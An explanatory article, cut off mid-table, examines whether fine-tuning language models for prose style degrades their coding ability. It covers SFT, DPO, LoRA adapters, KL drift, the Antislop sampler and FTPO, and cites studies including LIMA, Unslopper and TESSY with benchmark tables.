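# Does fine-tuning a language model on writing style harm its coding, and how can the trade-off be measured?

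## What a style fine-tune is and why it might affect coding

A style fine-tune is further training meant to change how a language model writes but not what it knows or can do. Hobbyists, small companies and academic groups make them from open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The usual target is slop, meaning words, phrases and sentence patterns that language models use far more often than human writers do, such as the em dash, "it's not X, it's Y" and the list of three.

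Suppose someone uses one open model to write both letters and Python scripts. On Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, they find Altworld's *Hemmingway-1*, a creative-writing model with 238 likes. Its prose may well be better, but does it still code as well as its starting model, the model before the fine-tune?

Style fine-tuning can improve a model's prose, but the gain isn't guaranteed. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared professionally trained writers with models imitating acclaimed authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing when the models worked only from examples in the prompt, but preferred the models' writing after the researchers fine-tuned them. However, the reviewer in Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) found one writing-focused model less predictable but "not necessarily any better". Because the benefit is uneven,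 even a moderate loss in coding ability could outweigh it.

### What training changes

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The procedure calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model writes both poems and code this way. Training changes the probabilities by changing the weights.

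Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example answers token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, it adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

that is, to raise the probability of each token given everything before it. A token that the model already gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Unexpected tokens therefore count for most, and human prose has plenty of tokens that a chat model does not expect. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Predicting tokens well one at a time doesn't ensure that whole texts come out like the examples: *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained with SFT fail to match the distribution of their training text.

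Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. With $c$ for the chosen answer, $r$ for the rejected one, $p_0$ for the starting model and $\sigma$ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, it reduces

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(c)}{p_0(c)} - \log\frac{p(r)}{p_0(r)}\right]\right).$$

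The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower the loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to other text, which nobody marked as preferred.

Either method can update all the weights or only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. For a matrix $W$ in the model, the adapter adds $BA$, the product of two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 65,536, or about 0.4%. passo.uno's *Fine-tuning an LLM to write docs like it's 1995* (2026) compares rank 8 to eight dials to tune. A user can remove the adapter to restore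 the starting model exactly, or merge it into the weights to get a single file. A small adapter can still have a large effect because, while active, it contributes to every calculation that uses $W$.

### Drift and forgetting

KL divergence measures how far one model's next-token probabilities lie from another's. Take a point in a sentence where only two tokens are possible, an em dash and a comma. The starting model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the tuned model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence of the tuned model from the starting model is

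$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.6} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.4} \approx -0.18 + 0.73 = 0.55.$$

KL is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. Swapping the two models gives 0.75, so anyone who reports a KL figure has to state the direction. In practice, people average KL over many positions in many texts.

At a point in a program where only one token is right, tuning might lower that token's probability from 0.99 to 0.98. The divergence is about 0.004, less than a hundredth of the figure for the em dash. Yet if a function needs 200 such tokens and the software samples from these probabilities, the chance of getting them all right falls from 13% to under 2%. This example exaggerates the effect, since real code often allows several good continuations and most people sample code more conservatively. Still, a low average divergence doesn't show that coding ability is unharmed, and a high one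 may only reflect the removal of em dashes.

KL divergence is more reliable for checking whether training changed the model at all. In Mercity's *Diversity-aware post-training for creative story generation (Qwen3-4B)*, a project to make short stories better and more varied, KL stayed near 0.0008 for 171 steps at the first learning rate, and every other measure stayed within its noise. Mercity called that adapter "effectively frozen" and raised the rate tenfold. Such a model would pass any test for coding harm, but that would not be evidence about the effects of style tuning.

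Forgetting happens when later training makes a model lose an ability it had. GMatherne's *qwen3-8b-human-sft* may be a small example. GMatherne trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 1,800 human answers from Stack Exchange and Reddit so that it would explain things in a human voice. A judge model (a language model that scores or compares texts) rated its accuracy on 16 teaching questions. The starting model scored 4.56 out of 5, the SFT version 3.25, and a version with DPO on top 2.88. The number of answers with at least one error rose from 3 to 11 and then 15. The change is large, though 16 questions is a small sample. The model may have lost the facts, or it may have picked up the forum habit of answering confidently whether or not the answer is right. GMatherne mentions a "forum register" side effect of the second kind.

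All of those answers were off-policy data, which is text from people or other models. On-policy data is sampled from the model being trained, so it already has a fair probability under the model and learning it usually requires smaller changes. In *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*, Kannike (2026) used data that was close to on-policy. The training set was 161 answers that were written by modified versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model and passed checks for slop, for damage and for doing what the prompt asked. On Kannike's own detector, slop fell from 121 to 12.5 per thousand words, and the model still answered 30 of 30 factual questions correctly. The data source may not explain the contrast with GMatherne's result, because the two projects also differ in model size, number of examples and type of test. A short factual quiz is easier to pass than a graded explanation.

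### Three kinds of style data

Plain human text is the simplest material to train on. For passo.uno's experiment, the writer cleaned a collection of Microsoft manuals from 1977 to 2005, containing more than 37 million words, cut it into 192,456 passages and paired each with an instruction from a template. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) took more care with the books of 30 living authors, matching excerpts with descriptions of their content and fine-tuning GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, to produce an author's prose from such a description. Both methods train the model on the texts' content as well as their style. The manuals gave passo.uno's models "some knowledge" along with the voice, and when the writer asked one of them about the web standard REST, it strayed into discussing SOAP, a different web protocol.

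Rewriting pairs match a passage in an unwanted style with the same content in the wanted style. People usually start with good prose and have a model rewrite it in the unwanted style, because models do this easily. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) used two Llama models (open models from Meta) to restate human passages from academic, technical and creative writing in formal, AI-like phrasing. A model is then trained to turn the AI version into the human one. Using two Llama models made the trained model less likely to learn only how to undo one model's habits. To the extent that the Llama models kept the meaning, most of what is left to learn from each pair is style.

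Preference pairs against overused phrases match a cleaner answer with one that has the unwanted habits. They suit DPO and can be partly on-policy. *What makes Astrea different*, which describes a 9-billion-parameter storytelling model from Altworld, reports that the chosen answers in its preference data came from two larger open models and the rejected ones from the model being trained. The rejected answers therefore contain that model's own habits rather than those of chatbots in general. Antislop, covered in the next section, narrows the comparison to the single token where an overused phrase begins.

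### Unslopper, a worked example

Nathan Breslow, who publishes as N8Programs, trained *Unslopper-30B-A3B* (2025) on rewriting pairs. Its model card, the page describing the published model, has enough detail to follow the whole process.

Breslow took 1,000 passages of literary fiction from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each passage ten times in succession. Each round added more of the patterns typical of AI prose. Each training example used the last version as the input and the original as the target, with the instruction "Rewrite this AI passage to sound more humanlike". Breslow then trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Training made a single pass through the data, in 1,000 steps of one example each.

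For the test, GPT-5.2 wrote 100 short stories of about 800 words each, and Unslopper rewrote them. As a control, Breslow had the starting model rewrite the same stories with the same prompt and settings. The "humanness" score is one minus the fraction of a text that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, classes as AI. Claude Opus 4.5 scored coherence, style and general quality from 1 to 10, and the quality figure below is the lowest of those three scores.

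| | GPT-5.2 original | After Unslopper | After the untuned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean humanness (0 to 1) | 0.000 | 0.481 | 0.003 |
| Weakest-point quality (1 to 10) | 8.60 | 7.96 | 7.82 |
| Stories that Pangram labelled AI | 100% | 30% | 99% |

The fine-tune clearly did what Breslow wanted, at least by the detector's standard. Of the remaining stories, Pangram labelled 45% mixed and 25% human.

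There is no sign that the fine-tune hurt the quality of the rewriting. Quality dropped by 0.64 points when Unslopper rewrote GPT-5.2's stories, which Breslow lists as a trade-off between quality and humanness. But it dropped by 0.78 when the untuned control rewrote them, without making them any more human, so most of the loss seems to come from having a smaller model do the rewriting. Unslopper scored 0.14 points higher than the control, with error ranges of 0.10 and 0.12. Anyone who compares a style-tuned model's coding only with a stronger model's could likewise blame the fine-tune for a loss that the starting model also produces.

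The model card reports no coding test. Breslow offers Unslopper as a post-processing step for writing assistants, and someone who uses it only that way can leave coding to another model. A loss of coding ability would matter to a user who wants one model for everything.

### How prose training can reach code

The model uses the same weights for fiction and code. Breslow's adapter covered 48 layers, the successive stages of calculation that every token passes through. *Qwen3 30B A3B Base bnb 4bit*, a page on a text-only sibling of Unslopper's starting model, lists 48 layers in total, so the adapter very probably changed every layer. Each layer of the sibling has 128 blocks of weights, known as experts, but uses only eight for a given token. Code may therefore run partly through experts that fiction seldom trains, which might limit the effect on coding. But Breslow also adapted the attention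 matrices, which combine information from earlier tokens and process every token in both fiction and code.

The training also does nothing to protect coding ability. Unslopper's 1,000 examples are literary fiction, so if a change to the weights improves the model's prose but makes its Python slightly worse, the training loss still falls and the change stays. DPO's comparison with the starting model doesn't solve this, because it applies only to the answers in the training pairs.

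The damage may still be small, because some habits of style seem to occupy very little of a model. Kannike found that flipping the sign of four neurons (single units inside the network) removed 70% of the "not X, but Y" constructions with almost no measured harm to the model. If most habits of style were like this one, a fine-tune could in principle change style with little effect on coding. But the finding covers only one habit, and Kannike states that code and tool use remain untested.

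Coding can also get worse without any forgetting. GMatherne reports that the tuned model "tends to over-explain" when asked for code, a one-word answer or JSON (a strict data format that other programs read). A friendly paragraph before the JSON is enough to break the program that receives it, even if the data are right. GMatherne gives no coding benchmark, so the size of this effect is unknown. Sampling settings can also cause coding errors. Breslow recommends a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. That may help a short story, but a program has to repeat its variable names exactly, and a user who keeps the setting for code could wrongly attribute the resulting errors to fine-tuning.

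The closest general evidence comes from training on specialist subjects rather than prose style. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that a model trained at a smaller learning rate lost substantially less general ability and learned the new domain about as well as it did at a larger one. None of the methods tested, including LoRA, removed the trade-off completely.

Some people who look at this evidence think style fine-tuning does little harm, because careful training can change a model's style while leaving its other abilities almost intact. Others think the harm is real, because learning to write like someone else moves the model away from the patterns its competence depends on. Still others doubt there is a general answer, because the loss varies with the starting model and the ability in question, and think users should test each case.

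## The case that style can be changed at little cost

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection that includes novels, forum posts, contracts and source code. The finished model can write any of these on request. The argument is that a style fine-tune therefore only has to change which existing style the model uses by default, rather than teach it a new one, and that a small change to the weights should be enough. If that change is also well targeted, it should not affect coding.

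There is good evidence that small changes can alter a language model's style. The evidence that they don't affect its other abilities is weaker, and almost none of it concerns coding.

### LIMA and what became of it

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version of this idea, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and the later training that makes it an assistant mostly teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a few examples should be enough to teach the format.

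"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an early Meta model with no assistant training, on 1,000 prompts and answers. Most came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. The questions varied widely, but the answers kept to one assistant-like voice. For instance, the researchers filtered out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person. Crowd workers then compared answers from the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, and in 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

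This result was impressive in 2023, but it came from teaching a raw model an assistant's format. A style fine-tune usually starts from a finished assistant, which has more skills that the training could damage. Zhou and colleagues judged LIMA by which answers people preferred, so their comparison couldn't show whether the training weakened any of the model's skills.

Later work has supported the claim that a model can learn style from few examples, but has weakened the claim that fine-tuning teaches little else. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of task examples. In maths, formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Coding scores also kept rising as they used more of a 10,000-example training set.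 They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar result in a 1-billion-parameter model, where a little SFT was enough to set the form of the answers and reasoning improved in later training that rewarded correct results.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths examples. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths word problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using the comparison prompt from LIMA, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24% of the time, so a preference test can miss a large gap in skill.

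Most of these results seem encouraging for someone who only wants to change a model's style, since style seems to take far less data to teach than competence. But a small amount of data may still be enough to damage a skill that took a lot of data to build. None of these experiments took a model that was already good at coding and measured its coding ability after style training.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the hypothesis precise. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. If the program $P$ can use a model with weights $\theta$, this becomes

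$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

The program has to contain everything the adaptation needs, such as training examples, an adapter or a prompt. The hypothesis is that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. In tests on maths, translation and instruction-following, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong scores on some of the tasks. That is slightly more than the size of a rank-8 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, stored at two bytes per number.

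Models with assistant training needed much shorter programs than raw pretrained ones, which is encouraging because most style fine-tunes start from an assistant. However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't test prose style, and their measure concerns the shortest program that exists. Ordinary SFT doesn't search for that program, so a fine-tune can change the model much more than the style requires.

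### Training on an author's text

In *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) trained LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7b on books by ten authors, including Jane Austen and P. G. Wodehouse, to imitate their prose style. A classifier for the ten authors attributed 87.9% of the output from this method, StyleTunedLM, to the intended author, compared with 69.3% for the untuned model with five excerpts in its prompt.

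These models struggled to follow instructions such as a request for a story with particular elements. Llama-2-7b is a raw pretrained model, and books don't teach it to do what a user asks. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second adapter on the LIMA examples and combined it with the style adapter by joining their matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix} B_{\text{style}} & B_{\text{LIMA}} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} A_{\text{style}} \\ A_{\text{LIMA}} \end{pmatrix} = B_{\text{style}}A_{\text{style}} + B_{\text{LIMA}}A_{\text{LIMA}}.$$

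Adding a Virginia Woolf adapter at full strength to the LIMA adapter, which gives the model the sum of both changes, moved none of the seven reported benchmark scores by more than 1.2 percentage points. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, rose from 33.6% to 34.0%.

This is weak evidence that style tuning is safe. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so the model's score had little room to fall. Similarity to Woolf's prose rose only from 0.57 to 0.70, so the combined model may have changed too little to do much harm. The baseline is also Llama with only the LIMA adapter, rather than the unmodified Llama, and the comparison includes no coding test.

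In another experiment, Liu and colleagues left people's names out of the training loss, so that a Wodehouse adapter wouldn't simply learn to write about Jeeves. The share of generated names that came from the training books fell from 50% to 23% for Wodehouse. They describe the effect on style as minimal, and it was small for Wodehouse, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 70% on average across all ten authors, and from 98% to 16% for George Orwell. Perhaps the classifier had been relying on names, or perhaps the adapters learned less of the style. Either way, style was less cleanly separated from content than it would have to be for the argument to hold.

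The Microsoft-manual experiment on passo.uno suggests that an easier way to keep instruction-following is to start from a model that already has it. Ferri Benedetti, the blog's author, trained six adapters for about $50 in total. The adapter for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced scraps of manual whatever the prompt. The adapters for the assistant versions of Llama and Qwen still answered prompts, including the one trained on the whole collection.

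Ferri Benedetti asked each model to document the C function `malloc()`, a made-up Windows function called `ConnectWifi()`, and REST. The outputs, published in *Documentation Style Fine-Tune* under the name theletterf (2026), show a clear change of style. The entries for `malloc()` lost their chatty openings and gained the section headings of an old manual. But there was no coding benchmark, and none of the three prompts asked for working software.

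One of the successes also looks worse from a programmer's point of view. The untuned Qwen model wrote an entry for `ConnectWifi()` and added that the function was hypothetical. Three of the four tuned Qwen versions documented it as real, and one of them invented constants and a header file for it. theletterf rightly counted this as a good imitation of the manuals, but in this case the change of style removed a warning that a programmer asking about a nonexistent function would want.

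### How Antislop finds and blocks overused phrases

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) offers the strongest evidence that a model's style can be changed with little harm to its other abilities. The researchers targeted particular words and phrases instead of a whole manner of writing, and tested maths and general knowledge before and after training. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

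To find a model's slop, they had it write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts and compared the frequency of each pattern $p$ with its frequency in human text:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}.$$

A pattern's ratio is its frequency in a model's stories divided by its frequency in human writing. The word "the" is common in both, so its ratio is near 1. A word that appears once per thousand words in the stories and once per hundred thousand in human writing has a ratio of 100. For Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, the ratio was 85,513 for the name "Elara" and 1,192 for the three-word pattern "heart hammered ribs" (the count skips small words such as "against"). Paech and colleagues then listed the most overused patterns. The settings for the 2,000-pattern list specify 1,000 single words, 500 two-word combinations and 500 three-word ones.

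The crudest way to enforce such a list is to forbid the first token of each pattern. But if the software splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", forbidding "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. With 8,000 patterns, this method cut Gemma's writing-quality score from 67.8 to 28 out of 100.

The Antislop sampler waits until a whole banned pattern has appeared. It then goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers that token's probability and picks again. The new probability is

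$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s},$$

where the user sets the strength $s$ between 0 and 1. At low strengths, a banned word can still appear when nothing else fits. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, $s$ is 0.2, and someone asks for an essay about tapestries. The model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "mural", 0.0005. The sampler lowers the first figure to 0.0099, but "mural" still has only about 5% of that. In this example, the sampler discards any candidate with less than 10% of the leader's probability, so "tapestry" stays.

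The sampler removed every listed pattern without lowering writing quality. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a user can switch it off before asking for code and use the original model unchanged. But in the paper's stress tests, the sampler cut output per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

### Final Token Preference Optimization

To avoid that slowdown, Paech and colleagues trained the preference into the weights with a method they call Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). The training data are on-policy because they come from the model's own sampling. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the token that began the banned pattern, and several alternatives that were also plausible under the model. In the paper's example, the text is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia",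 "Freya" and "Isolde".

FTPO works on logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Write $y[j]$ for the logit of token $j$ and $y_{\text{ref}}[j]$ for its value in the starting model. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_{\text{target}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda_{\text{nontarget}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}.$$

The preference part raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one. For each chosen token $c$ and the rejected token $r$, let $\Delta_c = y[c] - y[r]$. Then

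$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \ln(1 + e^{m-\Delta_c})}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m}, 0, 1\right).$$

Here $m$ is the margin by which the chosen token's logit must exceed the rejected token's, and "clamp" keeps the weight between 0 and 1. The default margin is 2 logits, which makes the chosen token about 7.4 times as probable as the rejected one. Once "Nadia" leads "Elara" by that much, the weight for "Nadia" is zero and it stops contributing to this part of the loss. DPO's loss has no such cut-off and keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so training keeps widening gaps that are already wide enough.

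The target part limits how far the chosen and rejected tokens themselves can move:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\left(|y[j]-y_{\text{ref}}[j]| - \tau, 0\right)^2,$$

where $T$ contains those tokens and $\tau$ is a distance they can move for free. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the setting for the 2,000-pattern run, a shift of 1.5 logits adds 1 to the sum and a shift of 4.5 adds 16. FTPO can therefore make the modest changes it needs, while very large ones quickly become expensive. This also discourages training from winning the comparison by pushing "Elara" down without limit.

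The non-target part holds every other token in the vocabulary in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} \left(y[j]-y_{\text{ref}}[j]\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is the set of remaining tokens. It has no free distance, and its weight in the 2,000-pattern run was 0.4, against 0.05 for the target part. Paech and colleagues penalise changes in logits here because a KL penalty would cause side effects. If "Elara" falls from a probability of 0.6 to almost nothing and no other logit moves, an unrelated token with a probability of 0.01 rises to 0.025, simply because probabilities have to add up to 1. A KL penalty would react to that rise and push on the unrelated token. The logit penalty ignores it.

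To limit the damage further, the researchers trained only the last five layers and the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits. They also stopped training once the chosen tokens scored higher than the rejected ones in 85% of cases.

### What the training cost

For comparison, Paech and colleagues ran DPO on the same preference pairs. The long-form column below gives Claude Sonnet 4's scores for stories of about 30,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored shorter pieces for writing quality.

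| | MMLU | GSM8K | Long-form writing | Writing quality | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, untuned | 0.590 | 0.888 | 51.3 | 67.8 | 0% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 0.559 | 0.876 | 47.5 | 68.9 | 92% |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 0.565 | 0.880 | 49.4 | 67.3 | 90% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 0.592 | 0.889 | 52.3 | 67.5 | 83% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 0.541 | 0.847 | 36.6 | 63.0 | 82% |
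| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 0.549 | 0.861 | 34.8 | 58.2 | 81% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 0.571 | 0.864 | 26.9 | 54.6 | 81% |
| Mistral-Small, untuned | 0.812 | 0.900 | 56.0 | 72.9 | 0% |
| FTPO, 1,000 patterns | 0.811 | 0.895 | 58.4 | 74.6 | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untuned | 0.801 | 0.929 | 36.8 | 64.3 | 0% |
| FTPO, 1,000 patterns | 0.799 | 0.923 | 35.6 | 63.2 | 66% |

FTPO removed more slop from Gemma than DPO did with every list, and it lost less on every other measure. With 8,000 patterns, it left MMLU and GSM8K scores essentially unchanged. FTPO also worked well on Mistral and Llama, but Llama's long stories became repetitive unless only its output layer was trained. That fine-tune removed only 66% of the patterns.

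The 2,000-pattern run is less reassuring because MMLU fell by 3.1 points, about 5% of the starting score. GSM8K fell by 1.2 points, which could easily be noise, since one standard error is about 0.9 points if the researchers used all 1,319 problems in the standard test. DPO's 4.1-point drop on GSM8K is harder to explain as noise.

Longer lists of banned patterns did less harm to MMLU under both methods, although one would expect them to interfere more. The reason is unclear, so it would be a mistake to treat the 8,000-pattern row as the normal amount of harm and the 2,000-pattern row as a fluke. A user who tracked only MMLU would have thought the longest list was DPO's safest run, but DPO's writing scores fell as the list grew, with long-form writing dropping from 36.6 to 26.9.

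The DPO comparison depends partly on the setting of $\beta$, which was 0.1 in these runs. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, raising $\beta$ to 1.0 kept DPO's loss of writing quality below 1%, but DPO then removed only 74.7% of the patterns, against 94.4% for FTPO.

Paech and colleagues also tested FTPO's safeguards by removing them, this time training Gemma until the chosen tokens won in 95% of cases. With the default settings, writing quality was 67.9, almost the same as the untuned model's 67.8. Raising the margin from 2 to 16, which in effect disables the cut-off, reduced quality to 19.6, and removing the target penalty reduced it to 39.7. These two versions removed 98% and 95% of the slop patterns, compared with 85% for the default. Making the target penalty eight times as strong kept quality at 69.7 but removed only 56% of them. The researchers didn't test removing the non-target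 penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

The run without the cut-off also shows that average drift predicts damage poorly. That run broke the model, while the default settings left it working. Yet the average fall in non-target tokens was almost the same, at 0.35 logits without the cut-off and 0.26 with the default settings. Chosen tokens rose by an average of 1.48 logits instead of 1.23. Only the rejected tokens moved much further, by 7.02 logits instead of 3.93.

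### Even narrower changes

Some developers try to limit the damage by changing less of the model. The developer of *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-StyleTune*, released in 2026, trained only the output layer, one of 733 blocks of weights, and reports 46.9% fewer clichés. Given the same text, every calculation before that layer is identical to the starting model's. This is about as close as fine-tuning gets to changing word choice alone. But the model also uses the output layer to choose tokens when it writes code, so the design makes harm to coding less likely without ruling it out.

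*Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) edits a single direction in a model's internal representation to control conversational tone rather than prose style. In one of the two models tested, MMLU fell from 69.24 to 68.75, and most of the other scores also fell by less than one point. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell from 59.05 to 55.64, and the second model's score on it fell by about as much. As with the made-up Windows function, the edit seems to have changed how readily the model asserts things, which is partly style and partly competence.

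### Does the argument extend to coding?

The comparison between FTPO and DPO supports the view that the right method can remove most of a model's slop with little measured harm. Both methods used the same preference pairs but produced very different results, so the target style alone can't explain the harm. However, if a model card on a public site mentions only "DPO to reduce slop", people choosing a model can't tell whether the training was harmless or badly damaged the model's long stories.

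It's also unclear how far the result applies to more ambitious fine-tunes. The 2,000-pattern list contained words and short phrases, and replacing "Elara" with "Nadia" is a much smaller change than learning to write like Woolf. Paech and colleagues used the sampler, not FTPO, to eliminate the "it's not X, it's Y" construction. Kannike's four-neuron edit suggests that some sentence patterns are also easy to isolate, but rhythm, structure and the choice of what to leave out may be harder.

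A more serious problem is that FTPO's penalties, like DPO's comparison with the starting model, apply only to the training examples, which all come from creative writing. The model's coding ability is safe only if small changes at the trained positions, confined to the last few layers, also mean small changes when it writes code. That is plausible, and the stable GSM8K scores support it, but Paech and colleagues did not test coding.

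Maths and general-knowledge scores are a poor substitute for a coding test, because they can badly underestimate a loss in coding. *Enemray* (2026) describes an adaptation of Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, to Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic. This was language training rather than style training, but the pattern of losses is relevant. The adapted model kept 95.5% of the starting model's accuracy on GSM8K, a maths test, and 91.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU. It kept only 84% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, where its score fell from 88.4% to 74.4%.

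Much of that loss may come from how the adapted model approached the problems rather than from lost coding knowledge. With its reasoning mode on, which lets it work through a problem before answering, it solved 87.8%, close to the starting model's 88.4%. But the starting model reached that score without reasoning, so the adapted model needed the extra step to come close.

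## The case that learning a new style damages competence

A language model learns to solve programming problems and to phrase its reasoning at the same time. If its skill depends partly on that phrasing, training it to write in a different style could make it worse at coding, even when every training example is correct.

The best evidence that learning a new style damages competence comes from experiments on reasoning style and conversational tone, and from a proof about a very simple classifier. None of it involved training on literary prose, and only some of it tested coding.

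### Imitating ChatGPT

The concern goes back to 2023, when developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to get a similar assistant cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained version did so 81% of the time.

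The models' knowledge did not improve after fine-tuning, and on some tests it got worse. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's fell from 20 to 15. Coding scores on HumanEval did not improve either.

Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the conversational training data conflicted with the tests. But ChatGPT's answers differed from LLaMA's in content as well as style. They contained facts that LLaMA hadn't learned, and training a model to state such facts may teach it to make up answers. Training on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test raised the two scores to 22 and 27, so imitation can also help. To show that style causes the harm, an experiment has to change the style of the training text but keep its content the same.

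### Reasoning in another model's style

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, attempted this with training data for code. They started from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking at length before its final answer. A common way to improve a small model is to have a stronger one (the teacher) solve many problems, then train the small one (the student) on the solutions. Their teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI.

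The student got worse at contest programming after training on 80,000 of the teacher's solutions to contest problems. Its score on LiveCodeBench-V5, a set of recent contest problems, fell from 55.09 to 41.32, and its score on OJBench, a harder contest test, fell from 18.75 to 8.73.

Huang and colleagues blamed the teacher's style. They divide the tokens of a solution into capability tokens, which do the work of solving the problem, and style tokens, which set the tone or link one step to the next. Code, numbers and deductions belong to the first group, and "wait", "but" and "okay, let's see" to the second. The training loss then splits the same way:

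$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{capability}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}.$$

A model already trained to reason has firm habits of phrasing, so it assigns low probability to many of the teacher's linking phrases. Because low-probability tokens have the most influence in SFT, part of the training goes toward making the student open with "We need to" instead of "Okay, let's see". Learning the new opening doesn't help the student solve problems, and it may disturb weights the student relies on to do so.

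The proposed remedy, TESSY, has the two models write each training solution together. The student first writes up to 20 tokens. A small classifier finds where the style tokens end, and the software discards everything after that point. The teacher then continues for up to 20 tokens, and a second classifier cuts its text at the first style token. If there is nothing to cut, the same model carries on. The models alternate until the thinking is finished, and the student writes the final answer alone. In one example, about deleting palindromes from a string, the teacher wrote the idea that followed the student's phrase "Alternatively, here's an idea".

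The teacher still generated about 78% of the tokens. The table compares this method with other ways of producing the solutions. Every version used the same problems. Each score is the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over several runs.

| Who wrote the training solutions | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | AIME 2025 (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.09 | 25.35 | 18.75 | 69.17 |
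| Teacher | 41.32 | 22.10 | 8.73 | 66.46 |
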